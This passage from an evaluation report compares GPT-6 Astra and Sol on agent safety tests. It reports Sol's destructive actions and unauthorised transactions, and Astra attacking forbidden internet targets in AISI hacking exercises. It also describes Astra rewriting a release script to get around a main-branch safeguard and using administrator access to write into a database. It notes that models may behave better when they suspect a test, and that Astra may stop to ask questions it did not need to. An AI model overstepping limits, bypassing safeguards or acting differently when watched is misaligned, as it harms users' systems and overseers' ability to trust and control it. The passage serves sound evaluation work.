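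The office tasks give some evidence about whether Sol's fault lay in its predictions or its measure. OpenAI ran them again with a written policy that told each model when to stop and get the user's approval. Sol's rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. If the policy said when to ask but not what each command would do, Sol must already have been able to recognise most of the risky actions but had not treated them as a reason to stop. The policy may also have made Sol examine its actions more closely, which would have improved its predictions too.

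Astra improved much less with the policy, from 3.4% to 3.0% unwanted outcomes overall, because it already followed most of the policy without being given it. Both models responded far more to a written rule than the small models in EffectWorld, which made purchases without asking even though they were instructed to confirm first.

### The limits OpenAI acknowledged

In its revision, OpenAI cautioned that a test without failures does not show that the model will be reliable elsewhere. The planted-flag test, for instance, involved only two off-limits services and unusually difficult exercises, so Astra's score of zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

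The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found failures in a closely related setting. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. With no instructions about whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked internet targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including by submitting malicious code to simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

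Astra never attacked the forbidden system in OpenAI's exercises but went out of bounds in 12% of AISI's. As with Sol, an explicit prohibition made a large difference, which suggests that Astra still sometimes treated the absence of a ban as permission. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacked only because it correctly believed the targets were fake, the result would be weaker evidence of how it treats real ones.

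Good behaviour may also result from a model suspecting that it is being tested. In the comparison on 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, and Sol received 73. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had voiced such suspicions, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement, though unspoken suspicion could still contribute.

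In most of the remaining flags, as in the virtual-machine case, Astra overstepped while trying to do what the user wanted. In one, a user asked it to release emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception. In another, it had to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal method didn't allow this, Astra used administrator access to write them directly into the database.

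A sceptical LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, rejects any company's general claim about alignment if it is based on counts from everyday tasks. This is a fair objection to calling a model "aligned" on this evidence, but a weaker one to the narrower finding that Astra destroys data and exceeds its instructions less often than Sol on such tasks, which is what most users of a coding agent need to know.

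OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra* warns that the model is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Some of Astra's safety may come from asking more often, which protects users only while they are available and pay attention to the questions.

Users also can't assume that related models behave equally well. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint on Codex's public issue tracker, the user lasertiger described asking GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family, to restart a server. The user reported that it wrecked the server's core services and caused losses of more than $10,000. This is one person's account, but the request was as ordinary as the ones that preceded the July deletions.
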